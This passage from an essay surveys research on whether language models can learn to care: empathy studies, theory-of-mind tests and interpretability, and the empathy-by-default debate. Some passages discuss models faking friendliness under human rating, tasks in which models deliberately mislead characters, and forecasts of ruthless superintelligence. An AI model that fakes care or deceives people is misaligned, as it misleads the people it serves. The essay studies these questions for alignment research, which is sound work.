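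Yudkowsky and Soares also think that human kindness depended on human limitations. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* mentions that people in tribal groups had a limited ability to deceive one another and to track how closely they were related. They may instead have relied on a general warmth towards familiar people, which would also have benefited friends who weren't relatives.

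*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* makes a related argument about deceit. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. This is far too little to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. It was simpler for genes to make people look like good friends by making them real friends. Gradient descent can store far more. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome. A model that size has room for an enormous number of separate patterns for sounding friendly in different situations.

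The size comparison is somewhat unfair, because the genome builds a brain that then learns for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions. Still, it is plausible that a language model can fake friendship more easily than a human ancestor could. This matters little during pre-training, which doesn't reward looking friendly, but it becomes important once people start to rate the model's answers.

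### Does empathy come with the text?

Someone could accept every row of the table and still think that pre-training makes models empathic. The people who wrote the text had already evolved empathy, and it influenced what they wrote. A model that learns to continue their writing might acquire empathy from it without having to raise a child or keep a friend.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supports a limited version of this argument, although he expects artificial superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says that AI trained to imitate people isn't ruthless by default, because the people it imitates aren't. He also notes that predicting and acting are more closely connected in a language model than in a person. People can predict what someone will say without saying it, but when someone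 uses a language model to write, the word it predicts becomes the next word it writes. So if it accurately predicts a kind person's replies, it can also produce kind replies.

Byrnes doesn't think this protection will last. He argues that to go far beyond what people already know, an AI would have to search for whatever actions achieve its goals, and he expects such a search to make it ruthless. Whether or not he is right, his argument for inheritance covers only what a model gets from imitation, so it offers less reassurance as more of the model's behaviour comes from later training that rewards results.

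Yudkowsky and Soares reject even the limited version. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She may become very good at acting drunk without getting drunk herself. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse, because she would start confusing one customer with another. They conclude that a model trained to speak kindly would only be acting kind.

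An actress can play a drunk character while sober, which shows that one can predict a state without being in it. It doesn't follow that a kind model must be performing. The actress has a reason to stay sober because being drunk would make her worse at her job, but caring about people need not make a model worse at predicting them. The analogy therefore shows only that good predictions are not enough to establish that a model cares.

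In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that language models learn to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who can predict a careless person's mistakes can portray that person accurately without being careless herself. A commenter replied that no model has unlimited capacity, and that the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that causes them.

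This reply seems to apply to caring as well. A devoted father in a long novel faces hundreds of choices. Instead of predicting each one separately, a model might find it simpler to learn a process that works out what would be good for the child and favours actions that bring it about. Such a process would have a lot in common with caring. But the same reasoning applies to the boy with the desk lid, whose behaviour is easiest to predict with a process that works out what would hurt and favours that. So emulation may give a model something like a caring process, along with many others, and the text determines which of them affects the next word.

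### Copying an outcome and undergoing a process

The absence of the missing pressures in the table doesn't prove that a model can't care, because a trait can survive copying by a very different process. A locksmith can copy a key without repeating the work of the person who designed the lock. The copy opens the door if it has the right shape, whereas even an accurate photograph of the key doesn't. Whether a model could learn to care from text depends on whether text conveys enough of how caring works, or only how it looks.

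Most text is what people were willing to let others read, and people writing for others have reasons to appear kind. A message from Tom telling Mara how sorry he is about her job may read the same whether he means it or his manager told him to send it. The model can learn the difference only if something else in the text reveals it, as the change of will does in the story of the nephews.

Human writing also reflects the limits of human sympathy. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave four language models 6,050 short accounts of emotional events, such as feeling sad after a job rejection. They told each model to answer as a member of a racial, national or religious group and to rate how strongly the person in the account felt the emotion. The ratings were generally higher when that person belonged to the group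 the model had been assigned.

The gap was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.73 standard deviations for race or ethnicity and 2.40 for nationality. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the same gaps were 0.66 and 0.33. These are standard deviations of averages across pairs of groups, which vary much less than single ratings, so the gaps may amount to only a few points on the 100-point scale. The models' post-training may also have affected the results.

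People have such gaps too, so the gaps alone don't show that a model's empathy is fake. The same model could also favour different groups depending on which character it was playing, which is more revealing. A person's sympathies come from their own upbringing, friends and rivals, and reading a sentence doesn't swap them for others. In this experiment, the sympathies seem to have belonged to the character rather than to the model as a whole.

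Other evidence suggests that models learn more from text than a stock of sympathetic phrases. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes giving models extra training on documents that favoured animal welfare and never mentioned humans. These models showed more compassion towards both animals and humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and the increase for humans survived later training to follow instructions. Merely memorising kind remarks about animals probably wouldn't have changed the models' answers about people. But the tests measured what the models wrote, so they can't distinguish caring from a broad habit of answering as a compassionate person would.

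Compassion learned from documents can also be fragile. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) further trained a model that had learned compassion for animals in this way. The model initially scored 60.2% on 30 English test questions. After training on examples of helpful answers, it scored 35.7%. After training on coding instead, it scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the initial score. The helpful examples contained no obvious reason to stop caring about animals. Perhaps they taught the model a more neutral style, and its compassion had been largely stylistic too.

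One might expect this fragility in a trait that a model copied without the pressures that produced it. In humans, selection still acts against the loss of parental care. Once pre-training ends, a model is no longer trained even to predict compassionate writing. If later training changes how it treats people, its compassion will last only if that training happens to favour it or leaves it intact.

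## How well do language models track what other people believe?

Pre-training should favour theory of mind, because a model that keeps track of what characters know will predict their behaviour better. Researchers have mostly tested for this with written versions of the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change and so believes something untrue. Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, which may no longer make some of the mistakes these tests found.

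### The transparent bag

In a 2024 paper, Michal Kosinski tested models on forty new false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them by hand, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. That year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony and other non-literal remarks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that Strachan's team took many tasks from earlier publications, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training. When Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote a set of tasks from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

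Tomer Ullman had already raised a more basic doubt in 2023. He took standard test items, such as one about someone who finds a bag with a misleading label, and changed a detail in each that reverses the correct answer.

| | Standard item | Ullman's altered item |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the bag | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| What the label says | "Chocolate" | "Chocolate" |
| What the bag is like | Opaque | Transparent |
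| What the finder will think is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |

GPT-3.5 passed many standard theory-of-mind tests but gave the same answers to the altered versions, as if it had learned how such stories usually end. Ullman concluded that the models were probably not using theory of mind.

Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of these errors came from misunderstanding the bag rather than from failing to track beliefs. A model that has only read about transparent plastic may not infer that the finder can see the popcorn. When they stated this explicitly, models corrected many of their errors. The reply is reasonable, but six-year-olds don't need to be told that people can see through a clear bag, and working out what another person can see is a large part of working out what they believe.

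Melanie Sclar and colleagues then built harder tests automatically. Their program, ExploreToM, generates stories about characters who enter and leave rooms, move objects and send one another messages. It records what each character has seen or heard, and searches for the stories that are hardest for models. On such stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). These scores aren't typical, because the program selects for failures. People would probably also do badly on stories chosen to confuse them, and Strachan's team found that adults sometimes fail altered items.

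### What models learn from text alone

The early dispute was mostly about a few commercial models whose training data outsiders could not inspect. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 41 models with downloadable weights. In a typical test story, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket, either while John is watching or while he is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence about where John looks for the book.

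The researchers didn't ask the models a question. They measured how much probability each model gave to the two possible endings:

$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{box}) - \log p(\text{basket})$$

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.3 and "basket" 0.1, its log odds are ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10. A model that takes account of what John knows should have higher log odds when John was away. The team wrote sixteen versions of each of twelve scenarios, varying which place the story mentioned first and which last, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last place mentioned.

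In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log odds reliably depended on whether John had seen the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, not much better than guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, while 613 people averaged 82.7%. A model with ten times as many weights as another scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. Neither the amount of training text nor post-training made a significant difference after adjusting for model size.

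One of the models that tied for first, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, had only been pre-trained. So learning to predict text can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, even without training on human ratings.

Trott and colleagues also asked whether the statistics of language could explain how people answer. If they could, John's presence or absence would make no further difference to people's answers after accounting for a model's log odds for the story. It did make a difference, whichever of the 41 models the researchers used. People therefore seem to bring something to the task that these models hadn't learned from text. Larger models might have learned it, though, as the biggest in the main analysis had only 32 billion weights. A smaller effect did look like a product of language. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last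 sentence said what John "thinks" than when it said where he looks, and the size of this effect in people was well within the range for models.

On an easier task, performance improves more abruptly with model size. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only one of them do it. The models had to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion weights were unreliable or tended to name whichever colour came last. Three with about 7 billion solved the task whatever the order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

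### Right answers, wrong beliefs

A model can correctly predict where someone will look for an object and still be wrong about what that person believes others think. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also answer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move the ball, so he has no reason to think she believes that.

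Their test therefore asks models to read a story and list what every character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It has 895 stories, with a reference list of about 25 statements for each. The score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's statements that match the list, with recall $R$, the share of the list that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model writes 20 statements, and 12 of them each match a different statement on the list of 24, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its $F_1$ is about 0.55.

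Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did best at listing beliefs, with an $F_1$ of 0.62, and answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Doing well on one test didn't always mean doing well on the other. Of the nine models that took both, Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and last at answering questions. Models listed plain facts from the stories more reliably than beliefs. When given the beliefs to classify, they judged whether a piece of information was private, shared or public with between 56% and 75% accuracy.

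The exact scores mean little, because another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. But the ranking stayed much the same, and so did the basic finding that a model can answer every question about a story correctly and still attribute knowledge of an event to someone who wasn't there.

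### The tailor, the surgeon and the bicycle

Some researchers have replaced stories with games in which a model has to use what it works out about another player. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses games based on Schelling points, which are choices that people make because they expect others to make them too. For instance, two friends who have lost each other at a station might both go to the main clock.

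In the game, two copies of a model each play someone with a profession, such as a tailor and a surgeon. Each copy chooses one of four words without communicating, and they win only if they choose the same one. For the tailor and surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each copy knows.

| What the players know | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most of the other 13 models |
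|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches, which suits both | Close to 100% | Less than half of games |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | Scalpel, because the surgeon can't guess "fabric" | Close to 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle, which suits neither | Struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player | 10–30% with that prompt, almost never without it |

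Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in one game out of sixteen, or about 6%. Many of the failures came from confusing private knowledge with shared knowledge. For example, the "tailor" would choose "fabric", although the "surgeon" could not have known that there was a tailor.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest leading model in these studies, clearly kept track of a partner's ignorance in the second condition. Its trouble with the third is harder to interpret because no people played the game, so we don't know how often they would settle on the bicycle. There were only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them itself, which might have given it an advantage.

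*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in games against an opponent. In the first game, the player was an employee who chose in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employee wanted to shirk without getting caught. A program played the employer and adjusted to what the employee seemed to expect, so a good player had to consider how their choices would influence the employer's.

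Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from the human average of about 27. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, because it shirked in about 95% of rounds however often it got caught. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 27.8. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. A higher score in such a game therefore doesn't necessarily come from better understanding what the other player is thinking.

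The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level. It also did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did worse. The team ran the models between August and October 2025, soon after GPT-5's release. The human players thought they were facing another person, but the programs had no minds to read, so GPT-5 may simply be very good at working out what a program will do next.

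### Knowing what Mary knows

People who understand what someone believes normally use it to predict what that person will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found that language models often don't. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers asked models three things:

- whether Mary is aware of the mould
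- whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould
- whether it was reasonable of her to pay

The correct answers are "no", "pay" and "yes". Three human annotators had to approve every aspect of a story before it went into the test, which left 1,147 stories. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%.

Claude 3 Haiku got the first question right for 87.2% of the stories, the second for 23.6% and the third for 16.7%. It answered correctly that Mary couldn't see the mould, but then predicted that she would report it. Stronger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (added in a later version of the paper) all scored above 95% on awareness but at least 30 points lower on behaviour. The best score on behaviour was 84.1%, from o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers.

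Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models seem to have answered as if Mary knew what the reader knows, much as young children do because of the "curse of knowledge". They may also have been predicting the plot instead of what Mary believed, since an author who mentions mouldy crisps in the first sentence of a story usually intends somebody to find them.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the ability to apply what they know or merely fail to use it. They measured the gap as

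$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on mental states} - \text{accuracy on behaviour and judgement}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on the SimpleToM stories, the difference was 71.9 points (99.4 − 27.5). When asked only about a character's behaviour, the model was 28.9% accurate. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised accuracy to 63.2%, and adding a little training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using information about the character's mental state.

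One remedy, adding a solved example to the prompt, raised the model's accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also depends on the test. On another set of stories it was at most 8.5 points for any of the three models, and on a third set Qwen2.5-7B did 7.3 points *better* on the applied questions. All three models were small, with 7 to 20 billion weights, so these results don't show how large the gap is in the leading models of October 2026.

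People with psychopathic traits show a similar gap between what they can do and what they tend to do. Likewise, asking a model directly what Mary knows may lead us to overestimate how much her ignorance will affect the model's other answers.

### Putting beliefs into people's heads

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task to test whether models can change what characters believe. They told a model what each character should end up believing, and the model had to produce those beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Sally wrong about where her marble is, a model has to let her see it in one place, send her out and then move it.

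The researchers tested six models on 600 such tasks. They also turned each task into a story with questions, to compare how the models acted with how they answered. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, as percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
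| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering, but it failed two thirds of the tasks when it had to act. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and it was the only model to do better than the 40 human participants. Each participant passed two easy tasks, then did 15 tasks by clicking and dragging. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's across the five settings, which included a hotel, a hospital and a wedding. The standard deviation was about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 1 for people.

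GPT-5's success at answering questions was almost unrelated to its success at acting. It succeeded in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. The researchers don't know why. One possibility is that developers now train models so heavily to act as agents that the acting version was more familiar.

The two tasks differ in how much help they give the model, which may explain why GPT-5 closed the gap here but not on the SimpleToM stories. Slater's team told the model exactly which beliefs mattered, much like the reminder that helped Llama with Mary. Gu's team left the model to infer that what Mary doesn't know will affect what she does, which is closer to how people usually use theory of mind in daily life.

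### The photograph and the Python variable

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it answers a false-belief question correctly. It might use a mechanism specific to reasoning about other minds, recall similar stories from training, or use something more general. To find out, Sahin and colleagues compared three tasks with the same structure but different subjects.

| Task | What keeps the original information | What then changes | Correct answer |
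|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away | The owner moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice will go to Elm Avenue |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue | The owner moves it to Juniper Lane | The photograph shows Elm Avenue |
| Python code | The program makes `b` a separate copy of the list `a` | The program changes `a` | `b` still has the old value |

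Each task also had a version in which the record stays up to date. Alice watches the truck move, or the photographer arrives after the change. In the code, `b = a` replaces `b = a.copy()`, so both names refer to the same list and any change to `a` shows up in `b`.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and checked some of the results in Gemma-2-27B. They looked at **attention heads**, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the word it is processing. Qwen has 1,920 of them. For each head, the researchers ran the model on two matched prompts, replaced the head's output on one prompt with its output on the other, and measured how the answer changed. If $A$ is the correct answer to the unaltered prompt and $B$ is the answer one would expect if the head carries the relevant information, the score is

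$$s = (z'_B - z'_A) - (z_B - z_A)$$

where $z$ is the model's internal score for an answer before the replacement and $z'$ the score after it. If $B$ was 4 points behind $A$ and is only 1 point behind afterwards, the head scores 3.

One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen's 48, responded to whether the record had gone out of date, and a second group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When both the record's status and the answer changed between prompts, the sum of the two groups' separate effects predicted the combined effect with a correlation of 0.98.

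The attention heads that mattered for an outdated belief were largely the same ones that mattered for an outdated photograph or code variable. Across all heads, scores for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with scores for code and at 0.76 with scores for photographs. Scores for photographs and code correlated at 0.85.

The same heads could carry different signals in different tasks, so the researchers also tested whether a signal from one task would work in another. They took the typical difference in the output of 22 heads between "out of date" and "up to date" cases, and added it to those heads' output while the model answered a question about a belief. The signal from belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 points on the model's internal scale, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph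 signal's effect on photograph questions, and 36% of the code signal's effect on code questions. The signals in the three tasks seem to overlap largely but not completely.

These were simple stories from three templates, with a single change in each. The team hasn't tested whether the same heads matter in the complicated stories that GPT-4o failed on, or in stories where one person has a belief about another's belief. Their method may also have missed circuits specific to beliefs.

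### Anna's cup

In related work published in July 2026, Steele and colleagues gave language models prompts saying that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. The models had to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true. To look for small parts of the models' internal activity that controlled the answer, the researchers copied such parts from one prompt to another.

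The researchers found one part of the model that holds the colour, whether the colour is a belief or a fact. When they located this part using questions about beliefs and used it to change answers about reality, or the reverse, it was roughly 85% to 95% as effective as when both sets of questions were of the same kind. A second part, which they call a router, becomes active at the end of the question and selects which colour the model gives. When they copied in the router from a different story, a model that was about to give the real colour gave the one Anna believed instead. This worked every time, and the other story's colour was never copied with it.

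The routers for belief and for reality are largely separate, and the models use both. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on what Anna thinks from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on the real colour from 100% to 2.2%.

Models can also infer a belief that the text doesn't state. In stories that said who painted the cup and which painter Carol saw, changing the painter she saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. Inferred beliefs are stored in much the same place inside the model as beliefs it has read.

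Both teams found that models store a piece of information separately from the mechanism that decides when to use it. Sahin's team found that this mechanism is general, while Steele's team found that it differs for belief and reality. The two sets of results are compatible if models have a general way of keeping one version of the world separate from another, and use it for beliefs among other things. The July study didn't include photographs or code, so a router that selects "the cup according to Anna" over "the cup as it is" might also select "the truck according to the photograph". Steele's team also report, in a companion paper, that a shared router handles fictional, hypothetical and past situations.

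### Is that theory of mind?

Human brains may track beliefs differently from language models. A region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to matching stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds, although some dispute it. One could conclude that models have no theory of mind and only keep track of information.

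That goes too far if theory of mind is an ability, which is how psychologists usually define it. Someone who uses the same memory for birthdays and telephone numbers still remembers birthdays. Similarly, a model that can reliably work out that Alice will drive to the wrong street has worked out what Alice believes, even if the same attention heads can do other things.

However, general machinery makes a good score on false-belief tasks less impressive. Such a score shows that a model can tell an outdated record from a current one. In the office scene, Tom has to infer from Mara's fixed smile and closed laptop that she has had bad news and wants to hide it. No earlier fact has gone out of date, so the heads that detect outdated beliefs may not help much. Sahin and colleagues make no claim about how models infer desires or intentions, and most other tests of theory of mind also focus on knowledge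 and belief.

Human writing is full of old letters, superseded plans and variables that keep their earlier values, and a model has to handle all of them to predict text well. Training could therefore select for a general mechanism for handling outdated information, even if stories about mistaken people were only a small part of the reason. Researchers could apply Sober's test by disabling these heads and comparing how much the prediction loss rises on fiction and on code.

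The attention heads process Alice's mistake much as they process an old value in a Python list. This is no evidence of the link between prediction and feeling that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest human ancestors had. The finding covers only simple false beliefs in two models, and it does not show how models represent emotions.

### Mary still buys the crisps

None of these tests measures caring, because models are scored on being right or on winning. In the employee game, the player who shirks most successfully does best. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can gain a point only if the other loses one. The tailor and the surgeon can win together, but each needs the other's cooperation to win, so the game can't distinguish goodwill from self-interest.

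Slater's team also asked models to mislead people. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which the researchers consider a good sign for safety. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, and people also found it harder to produce false beliefs. Misleading someone is harder because it requires controlling what they see, so a model can fail at it without having any scruples. The tasks also gave no reason for wanting anyone to hold a false belief, and Slater and colleagues say their results don't show when a model would choose to deceive.

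The same is true of the story about Mary. The correct answer is that she will pay for the mouldy crisps, and the test doesn't give a model the chance to warn her, so a model that would have warned her gets the same score as one that would have sold her the can.

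## Could learning to model feelings produce caring as a by-product?

A system that knows Mary can't see the mould still needs some reason to warn her. Human ancestors probably got such reasons from raising children, helping kin and keeping partners, none of which has a counterpart in pre-training. But some researchers argue that caring can appear without them, because a system that models minds efficiently and finds some of its own experiences bad will come to treat other people's bad experiences as bad too. This idea is called **empathy by default**. In Sober's terms, training would select *for* a compact model of the world, and caring would come with it, as the thumping noise comes with the heart.

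### From my pain to yours

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, begins with a problem that brains have to solve. Innate rewards are few and simple, such as pain and sweetness, but an animal can meet endlessly many situations and can't try them all to find out which ones hurt. It therefore needs a **learned value model**, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be by generalising from past rewards. It also needs one to plan, because planning means judging situations that haven't happened yet. His argument then runs as follows:

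1. A brain's model of the world is compact. It uses one concept of pain for everybody, because separate concepts for "pain that happens to me" and "pain that happens to others" would take at least twice as much storage and twice as much data to learn.
2. "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" therefore have similar representations in the brain.
3. The value model has learned from experience that "I am in pain" is bad.
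4. Value models tend to give similar values to similar situations, so this one marks "you are in pain" as bad too.

Suppose Tom's value model adds a number for "someone is in pain" to a number for "it's me". He has burned his hand several times, and the two numbers now add up to −10. Nothing he has experienced shows which feature is responsible. If both numbers started at zero, gradient descent would make each of them −5. When Mara burns her hand, only the first feature is present, so Tom's value model gives her burn a value of −5.

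The −5 is a mistaken forecast that Mara's burn will be bad for Tom, but a motive that begins as a mistake can still be real. If Tom keeps trying to spare Mara pain when he knows her pain can't hurt him, it is hard to say how this differs from caring.

Millidge treats theory of mind as separate from empathy and expects any good enough predictor to learn it. His example of theory of mind without empathy is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly towards a fixed goal. It would understand people very well but feel nothing for them. On this account, caring comes from having to estimate the value of situations by generalising from one's own experience, and AIXI never has to do this because it can look up the exact values. Millidge also suggests that psychopathy reflects a faulty value model.

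If Millidge is right, nearly all mammals should show some empathy, and more of it towards those most like themselves. He points out that people empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to humans. However, the same pattern would appear if evolution had favoured caring for kin and allies. Rats raised with another strain freed members of that strain but not of their own, which fits the prediction less well. Millidge could reply that the relevant similarity is inside the rat's model of the world, which experience can change, but that would make the prediction much harder to test.

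He also cites a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Their brains at first responded empathically to people on both sides, and only afterwards suppressed the response to the other side. This suggests people have a quick, indiscriminate reaction that they later learn to control. The finding doesn't show whether that reaction comes from a value model's mistake or from a mechanism that evolved to produce it.

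### One circuit for everyone

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, gave a shorter version in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. Sutskever wants companies to build AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He thinks people's empathy for animals emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", and he said people do this because it is the most efficient way.

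Efficiency is a good reason to expect shared circuits. Language models have them, since the attention heads that handle a character's outdated belief also handle photographs and Python lists. But using the same circuit for one's own feelings and another person's only makes it easier to work out what that person feels. It doesn't by itself produce caring. Millidge's argument needs a value model to get from "this is what your pain is like" to "your pain is bad", and Sutskever's shorter version leaves it out.

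### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, who expects future AI to be ruthless by default, first objected in the comments on Millidge's essay. Suppose a person's brain gets a reward when they eat chocolate. When they see someone else eating chocolate, their brain's value model may predict a reward, but none arrives. The brain adjusts after each error, so it should eventually stop predicting a reward when other people eat chocolate.

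Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, adds an example about tofu and feta. Both are pale foods that can be picked up with a fork, but adults who like tofu don't like feta just because it is similar. They have tasted both and formed a separate opinion of each. "I am eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed is eating tofu" are also similar, but only eating it myself makes me less hungry. A brain has to distinguish the two situations to make sensible predictions, and once it does, its value model can learn a separate value for each.

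A simple learning rule shows how fast the spillover could fade. After each experience, the predicted value $V$ moves part of the way towards the reward $r$ that actually arrived:

$$V \rightarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose Tom's own pain has a value of −10 and, in the case most favourable to Millidge, all of it carries over to Mara's pain. Seeing her in pain doesn't hurt Tom, so $r$ is 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, each observation moves the value halfway to zero, so after five observations it is −10 × 0.5⁵, or about −0.3. Slower learning only delays this. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value is about −5.9 after five observations and −0.05 after fifty.

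The result is different if the system can't separate self from other. It then has a single value for pain, whoever feels it, and its own injuries keep pushing that value back down. The last column of the table assumes the system gets hurt once between consecutive observations, with $\alpha$ again at 0.5.

| Times it has seen another in pain | Value of another's pain if it separates self from other | Value if it can't |
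|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −3.75 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −3.44 |
| 4 | −0.63 | −3.36 |
| 5 | −0.31 | −3.34 |

In the last column, the value never gets near zero and ends up alternating between about −3.3 after the system sees someone hurt and −6.7 after it gets hurt itself. Such a system would keep treating other people's pain as bad, but it would also underestimate how bad its own is, since the true value is −10. As a result, it would take too little care to avoid getting hurt. Almost any training that rewards accurate predictions would therefore push it to learn the difference between itself and others.

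More capable systems should be better at drawing that distinction, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get caring this way. Millidge suggests that larger models may have broader empathy because they generalise better, though he adds that they may also make finer distinctions.

Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that the overlap in concepts lasts, because thinking about another person's happiness will always use some of the same neurons as being happy. But he denies that this overlap motivates anyone for long.

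### Why doesn't human empathy fade?

Adults do mind other people's pain, sometimes enough to endure torture for their sake. If Byrnes is right about learning, something must stop the brain from correcting this "mistake", and he thinks it is an evolved mechanism. He suggested that the brain might recognise when a thought is a simulation of someone else and then withhold the error signal, but said he didn't know how it would do so.

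Millidge gave two answers in the comments. The first was that empathy often does fade. People become desensitised to sights they see repeatedly, and he believes they generally lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, though he offered no data for this. The second was that, where empathy lasts, the brain may pass the signal to a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issues a real reward or punishment. In that case, $r$ in the learning rule would no longer be zero. For example, the value of a friend's pain would settle at −4 if it brought a punishment of −4, while an enemy's pain would become pleasant, with a value of 2, if it brought a reward of 2.

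This second answer weakens the original claim considerably. Evolution seems to have had to build a region that tells friends from enemies and hands out rewards accordingly, and Byrnes complained that Millidge was vague about how it works. The remaining claim is that shared concepts gave evolution a head start. The behavior of rats that freed trapped cagemates fits this weaker claim better than the original. The rats got faster over two weeks, whereas spillover alone should have faded as they learned that another rat's confinement did them no harm.

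The default argument works better for affective empathy, such as wincing at someone's injury, than for caring, which involves helping. Byrnes points out that tensing one's stomach unnecessarily does very little harm, while failing to tense it before a punch can do a lot. If a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a blow only 2% of the time, it is still worth tensing every time, despite about 49 false alarms for each useful reaction. A brain should therefore be slow to unlearn such reflexes, so people may go on wincing at other people's injuries without any special mechanism. One commenter on Millidge's essay similarly argued that a harmless flinch can survive, but that learning should remove a habit of changing plans to avoid the flinch, because that habit puts the animal at a disadvantage.

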